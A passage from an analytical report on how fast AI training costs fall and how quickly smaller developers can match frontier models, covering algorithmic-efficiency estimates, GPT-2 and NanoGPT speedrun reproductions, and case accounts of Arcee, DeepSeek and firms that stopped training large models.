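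A small developer with a fixed budget of $5 million would wait 3.1 years to match Grok 4, but only 2.1 years if its budget doubled every year. To keep pace with the frontier, its budget would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year. It would then pass $50 million in less than two years, and the developer would no longer be a small actor. The leaders' spending may also slow, since Fogelson and colleagues point out that it can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. If compute grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the same measures would still converge or diverge, but convergence would take longer.

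### The spread of dangerous capabilities

Pilz and colleagues apply their model to capabilities such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. They expect most of these to appear first in the largest developers' models and to spread as training gets cheaper. This delay gives governments and developers time to test models, share information and prepare defences. Some specialised biological models might be exceptions. An early version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and these models might become dangerous at a similar scale.

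Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window". During this period, regulators can focus on a few developers, but those developers can also accumulate power. Limits based on training compute become less effective as the window closes. EU rules, for example, focus on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁵ FLOP model five years later with about 4 × 10²² FLOP, an amount a university group could afford. Others can use a model without waiting for these efficiency gains if its developer publishes the parameters or someone steals them.

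The type of harm determines how long the leaders' advantage matters. Fogelson and colleagues argue that some harms mainly require a model to cross a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. For these harms, restrictions on chips would only delay the spread of the capability. Other threats depend on quantities with no clear upper limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach or the speed of the attack, so larger developers could keep an advantage.

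Such an advantage could help defenders if leading developers used their best models to find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models could exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this may work in cybersecurity but doubt it would in biotechnology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped design.

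## Repeat experiments: what it now costs to reach an old result

How long a small developer has to wait to match an old model depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. One way to measure that improvement is to train a new model to an old model's result and compare what the two training runs cost.

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that classified pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. They also cite research showing that better methods halved the compute needed for this target every nine months, a 40-fold reduction over four years. Hardware performance per dollar of purchase price doubled about every two years, a fourfold gain over the same period. Together, the two trends would cut the cost 160-fold, not far from the actual fall of at least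 200-fold.

Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at no less than $4.6 million at 2020 cloud prices. Two years later, the company MosaicML claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that, or $460,000. The saving is smaller when measured against Epoch AI's $2 million estimate for GPT-3, which is only about four times as much as $460,000.

### Training GPT-2 again

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has trained models comparable to GPT-2 several times and published the code. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), he estimates that OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that comes to about $43,000. He took these figures from a 2019 Reddit thread and an online description of the model, so the original cost is uncertain.

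| Run | Target | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | The original model | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| llm.c, 2024 | Reproduce the model | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | Slightly outperform it | 8 H100s | 12 hours | $288 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | Beat its CORE score | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| nanochat, March 2026 | Beat its CORE score | 8 H100s | 1.65 hours | $40 |

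The 2024 run used llm.c, Karpathy's compact training program, on a machine that cost $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. His later project, nanochat, covers every stage of building a small chatbot. Willison (2025) gave a rental price of $24 an hour when nanochat launched, and the table uses that price for all the nanochat runs. At the median advertised price in November 2026, $3.92 per chip-hour, the fastest run would cost about $52.

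GPT-2 scores 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The nanochat leaderboard records how long it takes to train a new model that beats that score, excluding testing time. After January, a switch to 8-bit numbers and a slightly different model size cut the time to 2.91 hours. Larger batches cut it to 2.76 hours, and different training text cut it to 2.02. The record later fell to 1.65 hours, on 14 March according to RepoPilot, a service that summarises software projects. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* credits tuning by AI agents for the improvement on 2.02 hours.

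### Cheaper operations and fewer operations

Epoch AI's estimate of training compute for GPT-2, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, makes it possible to separate better methods from cheaper hardware. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP an hour, so the 3.04-hour run took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 57 times less than GPT-2. The rest of the saving came from paying less for each operation:

| Period | Total fall in cost | From fewer operations | From cheaper operations |
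|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 (llm.c) | 64× | 7× | 9× |
| 2024 to January 2026 (nanochat) | 9× | 8× | 1.2× |
| Whole period | 590× | 57× | 10× |

Since 2024, nearly all of the saving has come from better methods and training text, because the type of machine stayed the same and its hourly price barely fell. The split between fewer operations and cheaper operations is approximate because it depends on utilisation. If nanochat's January run reached 60% utilisation, it needed only 38 times fewer operations than GPT-2, and each operation was 15 times cheaper.

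*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, offers a similar split as a guess. It attributes a 40-fold reduction in the number of operations to better learning algorithms (a factor of 5) and better text (a factor of 8). It also attributes a 6-fold drop in cost to cheaper hardware and a 2.5-fold drop to software that uses the hardware more fully.

Using CORE as the test probably favours nanochat. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Karpathy's January run used text selected for its educational value. CORE tests the kind of knowledge that educational text contains, so the saving could be smaller on a test of, say, casual conversation.

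### The NanoGPT speed contest

*Modded-NanoGPT* is a public contest with a smaller target. Entrants race to train a language model on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Karpathy's llm.c took the equivalent of 45 minutes to reach that loss with the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 124 million parameters. Everyone uses the same hardware, so only better methods and software can improve the record.

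| Date | Time to reach the target | Cost at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | $18.00 |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | $1.20 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | $0.93 |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | $0.54 |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | $0.52 |

Newer chips alone saved little money on this task. Willison (2024) reported that Karpathy trained the same small model on eight A100s in 90 minutes for $20. Moving to H100s halved the time but cut the cost by only about 10%.

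The record improved 15-fold in the first eight months, then only 2.3-fold in the next 17, or about 1.8-fold a year. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists more than a dozen techniques already in use when progress stalled in the first half of 2025. They include Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), and 8-bit arithmetic in part of the model. Later gains were harder to find. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three students in a Yale course tried dozens of ideas that failed before a small change to the attention layers let them skip 30 training steps, which saved 0.6 seconds. Wang (2026) credits the June record to a project that used AI to do the research.

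The price of a record run doesn't include the cost of finding the method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest scored by number of training steps, which mainly allows changes to the optimizer. They used about 14,000 H200-hours on about 10,000 runs and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At $3 per chip-hour, this 2% improvement would have cost about $42,000, roughly as much as training GPT-2 in 2019. Others can now copy the improvement without paying for the search.

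People who train such models without the contest's refinements get a weaker model for the same money. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 29*, describes training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 at home on one RTX 3090, a gaming card. Training took 48 hours, and the model was worse than OpenAI's original.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

A repeated run measures progress towards one target. To estimate how fast methods improve more generally, most researchers compare the compute and performance of many existing models. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024, starts from a formula for a model's loss:

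L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the irreducible part of the loss, and the other letters are constants. The study represents better methods as if they made the model and its training text larger each year:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)),

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the current year and Y₀ a reference year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer needs e^(a+b) times less compute each year for the same loss. If a parameter became worth 1.5 times as much each year and a token twice as much, for example, the compute needed would fall threefold. Threefold is also the study's central estimate.

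This approach assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's objection that differences between developers could make the true rate much higher or lower. For example, if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can't easily separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test results instead of loss. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so the researchers placed many tests and models on a common scale. Their main method implies that the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold a year. Two other analyses of the data gave tenfold and 20-fold.

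The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates. It estimates how much compute later developers need to match a level of test performance already reached. For each level, it fits a line through the models that got there with less compute than any earlier model. In the median line, the compute required falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement gives about 60-fold.

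Some trend lines of this kind are based on very few models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, training would become about 240 million (5¹²) times as efficient in a year.

Progress has been much slower in controlled experiments. Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment trained combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. The newest text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The measured gain from changing both together was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two savings, even though the effects of text and recipe on test scores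 were mostly independent in the experiment.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss formula fitted to past models | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Many tests on one scale | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Most efficient model at each test level | 16–60× | 2–200× (the researcher's forecast for the next year) |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | New training runs with old and new recipes and text | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

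The 2024 estimate and the controlled experiment cover only pre-training, while the two estimates from late 2025 also capture some gains from post-training. The narrow range in the last row reflects noise in one set of small runs and doesn't cover uncertainty about the rate for large models. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

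Distillation can also raise the measured rate for developers who are catching up. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from while using about 3% of that model's training compute. Training on text written by larger models can save more. Both methods save a small developer money, but only after someone has paid to train the stronger model.

The estimated gain from better methods also depends on the target chosen. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that better methods had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made methods look less important, because early models could have reached it with only a little more compute. With a much harder target, early models might have needed almost unlimited compute, so nearly all of the gain would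 appear to come from methods.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues varied one part of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. For improvements they couldn't test well, they used estimates from other studies.

| Change | What it affects | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | How the size of updates changes during training | Negligible |
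| Activation function | The non-linear step inside each layer | Small |
| Position encoding | How the model represents word order | Small |
| Normalisation | How the model keeps its internal numbers in a stable range | Larger, but under 2× |
| Optimizer | How gradients change the parameters | Larger, but under 2× |
| Mixture-of-experts | How many parameters work on each token | About 2× (other studies) |
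| Tokenizer | How the model divides text into tokens | 1.68× (other studies, very uncertain) |
| Training text | What the model learns from | Up to 3× (other studies, very uncertain) |

The improvements partly overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding the estimates from other studies brings the total to about 76-fold, far short of Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000-fold.

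Gundlach and colleagues then trained the models at several sizes. A transformer without the newer improvements to its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM fell further behind, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

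The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. Above a floor that neither can pass, the LSTM's loss falls as k₁ × C^(−p) and the transformer's as k₂ × C^(−q), where C is training compute. If the transformer can match an LSTM with f times less compute, then

k₂ × (C/f)^(−q) = k₁ × C^(−p),

which gives

f = (k₁/k₂)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

The saving stays constant if p and q are equal, and grows with compute if q is larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformer (q). Together with the two gaps above, that implies an exponent of about 0.067 for the LSTM (p). A thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute would therefore multiply the saving by about seven.

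They extend the trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, and estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. DeepMind's better balance between model size and training text reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements by a factor of 2.6. Together, these make a reduction of about 3,360-fold, with the first two changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The 3.7 figure assumes that developers had previously followed OpenAI's advice on model size, but for many models it is unclear whether they had.

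*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has convinced some economists that past progress was biased toward large scale, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as conclusively shown. Epoch AI is more cautious, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation covers at least five further orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent little effort on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25%. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore fairly good, but the 352-fold figure could be far off.

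### What small developers gain

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new methods have helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones. They estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over ten years.

But 10¹⁶ FLOP costs only about a cent at the rate implied by Llama 3.1-405B's training cost. A university group with $100,000 could afford about 8 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which the estimated gain exceeds 3,000-fold. So even quite small developers get most of the transformer's advantage. They are more likely to miss out on newer methods that only help in runs they can't afford.

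Small developers also have more trouble finding such methods. Karpathy found that settings tuned on smaller models didn't always carry over to the model he wanted to train, and some techniques from the speed contest failed in nanochat. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Methods can also look bad at small scale but work well at large scale, so a university group might discard a valuable one.

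Better training text may help small developers more than large ones. Dwarkesh Podcast's discussion suggests that small models gain most from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A very large model can learn from text of mixed quality and may need the extra quantity. The podcast's experiment didn't test this at larger scales, but if the suggestion is right, good public text collections partly make up for small developers' smaller gains from methods that work best at the frontier.

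GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the fall in its training cost came from replacing LSTMs. The operations needed to train it fell roughly 57-fold over seven years, or about 1.8-fold a year, which is close to the rate in the controlled experiment and well below threefold. If methods improved at that rate and hardware improved 1.49-fold a year, a developer with $5 million would need about 4.7 years to match Grok 4, compared with 3.1 years if methods improved threefold a year.

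Applying GPT-2's rate to Grok 4 is a large extrapolation, because Grok 4's training took about 250,000 times as much compute. One rented machine is enough to repeat GPT-2, and people have had seven years to learn what works. A developer trying to match a recent model needs many connected machines and may not know how the original developer prepared the text or did post-training.

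## Case accounts: large models trained by small and mid-sized developers

Around the end of 2025, Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with about 30 employees, trained Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, on 2,048 connected chips. The company says the whole effort cost $20 million. The table compares Trinity Large with four other models from outside the leading laboratories.

| Developer and model | Money raised | Parameters (total / active) | Tokens | Chips | Days | Stated cost | Training compute |
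|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee AI, Trinity Large (January 2026) | $30–50 million | 400 billion / 13 billion | 17 trillion | 2,048 B300s | 33 | $20 million for four models, all expenses | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek, V3 (December 2024) | Funded by its parent, a hedge fund | 671 billion / 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 H800s | about 54 | $5.6 million, final run only | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
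| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 70B (September 2025) | Public grant of computer time | 70 billion / 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4,096 GH200s | about 90 | – | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling (July 2026) | at least $2 billion | 975 billion / 41 billion | 45 trillion | – | – | – | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 4 (November 2026) | at least €2.5 billion | 1.05 trillion / 52 billion | – | – | – | – | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens |

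The last column estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the token count for Trinity Large, whose training compute comes to about 1/380 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Inkling used about 1/45 as much compute as Grok 4. Its 45 trillion training tokens include images, audio and video as well as text, according to *Inkling* (Willison, 2026).

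Mistral (2026) gives the size of Mistral Large 4 but not how much data it was trained on. Training it on as many tokens as Trinity Large would have taken 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training it on as many as Inkling would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁵. Mistral disclosed a little more about the model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, which it trained on 3,000 H200s.

### Which of these developers are small

Arcee is the only one of the five that counts as small. Before this project, it did most of its training on 64 H100s. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion one year before it released its first model. Mistral, a French company, raised €1.7 billion in a single round in September 2025. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it trained V3, but its parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, had already built a cluster of 10,000 A100s.

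Apertus came from universities, which usually have far less computing than any of these companies. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed it, and *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant of time on the centre's Alps supercomputer. The developers estimated that pre-training takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Each chip includes a GPU similar to an H100, so renting that much computing at the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour would have cost about $15 million. A small firm could afford that, but it is 150 times the most that a typical university group can spend. A public computing centre can provide this much computing for one national project, but not for every group that wants to train a model.

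### Preparing a large run in six months

Arcee used to customise other companies' open-weight models for business customers. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, its chief executive, Mark McQuade, says it started training its own models because Meta had moved away from Llama and many American customers didn't want to use Chinese models. Arcee decided in July 2025 to train a very large model and aimed to release it in January.

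That left no time to test every design choice. Lucas Atkins, the chief technology officer, says the team spent about two months choosing a design, mostly from methods that others had published. For its model with 400 billion parameters, the team picked the optimizer Muon because the developers of the Chinese model Kimi had already trained a large model with it. Muon had become popular through the NanoGPT speed contest, in training runs costing a dollar or two.

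Two smaller models served as trial runs. Trinity Nano has 6 billion total parameters, of which 1 billion are active, and Trinity Mini has 26 billion, of which 3 billion are active. Each was trained on 10 trillion tokens using 512 H200s, which took just over 30 days for Nano and about 45 days for Mini.

Thirteen Arcee employees worked on the models every day, but they had a lot of expert help from outside, which a small firm can buy. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, selected the text and used AI models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of it, mostly by rewriting web pages. Prime Intellect managed the chips. Sirovatka and colleagues credit 30 people at DatologyAI, and seven of the report's authors work at Prime Intellect.

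### How the first runs failed

The first attempts to train Trinity Large went wrong. Atkins says the training logs looked much like those of the smaller models until about a trillion tokens, when the experts began to collapse. No sign of this had appeared in the rehearsals. A trillion tokens takes about two days at the average speed of the finished run, and Atkins describes the first ten days as very unstable. Ten days on the cluster is about 490,000 chip-hours, or roughly $2 million at $4 per chip-hour.

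A mixture-of-experts model works well only if its router spreads the tokens fairly evenly. Trinity Large's router picks 4 of 256 experts for each token, so the average expert handles one token in 64. In the failed runs, the loads started out balanced but gradually drifted apart. Then the imbalance shot up, and the loss stopped falling. The team measured the imbalance as

MaxVio = (largest load − average load) / average load.

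This is 0 when every expert handles the same number of tokens, and 63 when one expert handles all of them.

The team first tried three remedies: making smaller updates to the parameters and changing two settings of the model's normalisation. Each helped for a while, but the experts collapsed again. With little time left, the team then made six changes at once:

1. It adopted a new method for balancing the load between experts.
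2. It switched the main multiplications from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers.
3. It added a penalty to stop the model's output scores from growing too large.
4. It added a small penalty for using the experts unevenly within a single stretch of text.
5. It used six ordinary dense layers at the start of the model instead of three.
6. It stopped tokens from drawing on unrelated documents in the same training sequence.

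After these changes, the load stayed balanced for the rest of the run. The third change didn't take effect at first because a bug set the penalty to zero. The team noticed that the scores were still growing and added the penalty partway through the run. They used a hundredth of the planned strength because larger values destabilised the model.

The new balancing method changes how the router corrects itself. Each expert has an adjustable bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it chooses. The usual method raises or lowers the bias by a fixed step, whether the expert is slightly or severely overloaded, so the bias never settles exactly where it should. Arcee's method instead starts from a step of

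λ × tanh(κ × (average load − expert's load) / average load),

where λ is 0.0005 and κ is 2. An expert with twice the average load gets a step of −0.00048, while one that is 1% over gets only −0.00001. The method then adjusts the steps so that they average zero and blends each with earlier ones to smooth out noise.

Sirovatka and colleagues offer only a hypothesis that the old balancing method was the root cause of the failures, though The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* presents this as fact. Sirovatka's team made the changes together and had no time to test them separately, so nobody knows which ones were necessary.

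The team also had trouble with the hardware. B300s were so new that early versions of PyTorch, the software underlying the training program, didn't fully support them, and some later versions ran slowly on them. The team searched the daily releases for one that worked well. Chips failed intermittently until the manufacturer's updates reduced the problem, and the data centre once took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. To limit disruption, the team kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off if three minutes passed without a completed training step.

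The team's software at first fed long documents into training in consecutive pieces, so one document could dominate several steps in a row. For the last part of the run, the team kept thousands of documents open at once and picked pieces from them at random. The loss then varied 2.4 times less from step to step, though the mix of training text changed at the same time.

This is one company's account, but it suggests that $20 million alone would not have been enough. A less experienced team could have used its cluster time on runs that collapsed after two days, and Arcee could not have afforded many more attempts.

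### What the $20 million covered

Arcee says it spent $20 million on computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. Interconnects quotes the full statement, which is easy to misread as giving the cost of a single training run.

The run for Trinity Large took 1.6 million chip-hours. If a B300 cost about $4 an hour, roughly what a B200 cost at the start of 2026, the chip time cost $6.5 million. At $2.50 an hour for an H200, Nano and Mini together added about $2.3 million. Arcee may have paid different prices, but on these assumptions more than half of the money went to other things, such as failed runs, post-training, data and staff.

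Arcee also got fairly low throughput from its chips. Dividing the training compute by the chip-hours gives 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, only about 10% of a B300's peak at 16 bits. The same calculation gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ for each of DeepSeek's H800s, which have less than half the B300's peak speed. DeepSeek had written much of its own software for 8-bit training and for communication between chips. Trinity Large is also unusually sparse, so it moves more data per operation, and the 33 days may include interruptions.

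These costs suggest that the earlier conversion from dollars to compute is optimistic for a newcomer. At 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $20 million would buy 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 11 times the compute used to train Trinity Large. Spending on everything besides the final run accounts for a factor of about three in this gap, and getting fewer FLOP per dollar of chip time accounts for a factor of nearly four.

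Reports differ on how much of its capital Arcee risked. The Decoder says the project used about half of the venture capital the company had raised. McQuade says Arcee committed 65–70% of its capital, which fits the $29.5 million total in VentureBeat's *Arcee aims to reboot U.S. open source AI with new Trinity models*. But a Wall Street Journal story in Mint gives a total of $50 million, which would make the share 40%. Even at 40%, a failed run could have ruined the company.

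Arcee also gave up income, which the $20 million doesn't include. The same people trained its models and customised models for customers, so it cut back sharply on customer work.

Arcee published the $20 million figure in January, when it released an unfinished version of the model, so the figure probably leaves out much of the later work. Arcee had used most of its cluster time for pre-training, and the January version scored only 24% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A later version with more post-training scored 96%, according to The Decoder.

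Arcee AI raised its Series B in September at a valuation of over $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). It had been seeking more than $200 million to train a model with over a trillion parameters, according to Forbes' *Najbolji otvoreni AI modeli dolaze iz Kine. Ovaj startup želi to promijeniti*. If it spends much of that amount on one training run, it will no longer be a small developer.

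### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's cost figure covers much less than Arcee's. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" multiplies 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, and the rest went to extending the model to longer texts and to post-training. According to the report, the total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data.

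Commentators overlooked that exclusion in January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot became hugely popular and they compared $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. SemiAnalysis responded that the figure was a small part of DeepSeek's costs. It estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and that their servers had cost around $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was cheaper, but by a much smaller ratio than people were quoting. He was writing about a competitor, in an essay that argued for stricter limits on chip exports to China.

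DeepSeek's figures for the final training run are consistent. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the reported GPU-hours could deliver at about 35% of an H800's 16-bit peak. That rate is ordinary for a well-run cluster, and DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers made it easier to reach. The estimate of 50,000 chips comes from outsiders, and a cluster that size would have served many purposes, so counting either all or none of its cost toward V3 would be misleading.

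$5.6 million is a fair price for renting the chips once a developer knows exactly what to do. A newcomer would need more, about $17 million if its other expenses were as large relative to the final run as Arcee's. A developer that bought the chips would have to spend far more up front, since 2,048 chips at the H100's 2023 price of $30,000 come to $61 million before servers and networking.

Some stated costs leave out even more. The $294,000 that Forbes says DeepSeek spent on training its reasoning model R1 excludes the cost of V3, the model DeepSeek trained further to make R1. Forbes gives this figure alongside an investor's estimate of over $300 million for Meta's Llama 4.

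The final training run can be a small share of what a company spends. Inkling's run would have cost Thinking Machines Lab about $19 million at DeepSeek's cost per operation, or $54 million at the rate estimated for Trinity Large. These amounts are 1–3% of the $2 billion the company had raised.

### Companies that stopped

Runs that end in a release are the easiest to find, so the table makes success look more common than it is. Several companies with much more money than Arcee have given up training large models.

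Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in a single round in 2023 and trained a model that it claimed came close to GPT-4. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff. Inflection turned to business products, and its new chief executive later said it was no longer competing to build the most advanced models. That June, Amazon hired the chief executive and several other founders of Adept, which had raised over $400 million to build AI agents. Adept said that continuing to train its own large models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising.

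Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, licensed its technology to Google in August 2024, and its founders joined Google. Dominic Perella, then its interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very well-funded start-up, and the company switched to building on other developers' models. The German company Aleph Alpha also changed its strategy that year. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough to make a business.

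The Chinese company 01.AI stopped pre-training its largest models around the end of 2024 and later built products on DeepSeek's models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, argued that only the biggest technology companies could keep paying for such training.

All five had already shown they could train large models. They stopped because each model soon needed a more expensive replacement, and they did not expect customers or investors to pay for it. Arcee faces the same problem. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed its leaders for Interconnects, expects a model like Trinity Large to have little relevance after a year.

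Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, told the Wall Street Journal that other funds repeatedly turned the company down because its success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Mint reports that AI start-ups raised $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly two-thirds of which went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Most of the five companies changed course before DeepSeek published its methods for training V3, and a similar company might decide differently today. But failures at Arcee's scale are hard to count, because a 30-person company whose model's experts kept collapsing would probably run out of money without publishing a report.

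### What $1 million, $20 million and $1 billion have bought

At the H200 price assumed above, about $1 million of chip time was enough to train Trinity Nano and would also have covered Covenant-72B's run on an ordinary cluster. Staff and data would have cost extra.

Arcee spent $20 million in total on Trinity Large and three smaller models. The base version of Trinity Large met Arcee's original target by scoring about as well as the base version of GLM 4.5, a Chinese model from mid-2025 with about two and a half times as many active parameters. DeepSeek's final training run cost less than a third of Arcee's total, but DeepSeek could draw on years of its own research and a cluster it already had.

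No developer in these accounts is known to have spent $1 billion on a single training run, and even Grok 4's cost about half that, by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies that raised $1 billion or more have had very different results. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which used about eight times as much training compute as Trinity Large. Inflection trained several models and then stopped competing to build large ones. Reflection AI, which also aims to build leading American open-weight models, had raised more than $2 billion by the summer of 2026 but had not yet released one.

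## Field data: how far others trail the leading laboratories

A developer can trail the frontier by years in compute but only by months in capability. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Epoch AI scores it at 148.2 on its capabilities index, slightly above the 147.4 of Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier. K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took 86 times as much. Frontier training compute had passed K2.5's level by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, so K2.5 trailed the frontier in compute by at least 34 months.

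### Who has trained at GPT-4's scale

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that threshold, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. They came from 12 developers:

| Developer | Models at 10²⁵ FLOP or more |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
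| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, xAI | 2 each |
| Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 2 each |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each |

At least four more have appeared since: Grok 4, GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and, if its training compute is estimated with the 6 × N × D formula, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

Many of these figures are rough. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred training compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the ten models from outside the five leading developers have estimates of 1.0 to 1.2 × 10²⁵, so a small error could put them below the threshold.

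The first model from outside the five was Inflection-2, announced in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4. It used about half of GPT-4's compute. The first model from outside the five to match GPT-4's estimated compute was Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

None of the 12 developers is clearly a small actor. Yet a small actor should be able to afford the final run alone, because 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $13 million at the rate implied by Llama 3.1-405B, or $19 million at the October 2026 price of completed H100 rentals. The other expenses are probably the obstacle. At Arcee's overall cost per operation, which includes staff, data and failed runs, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $150 million.

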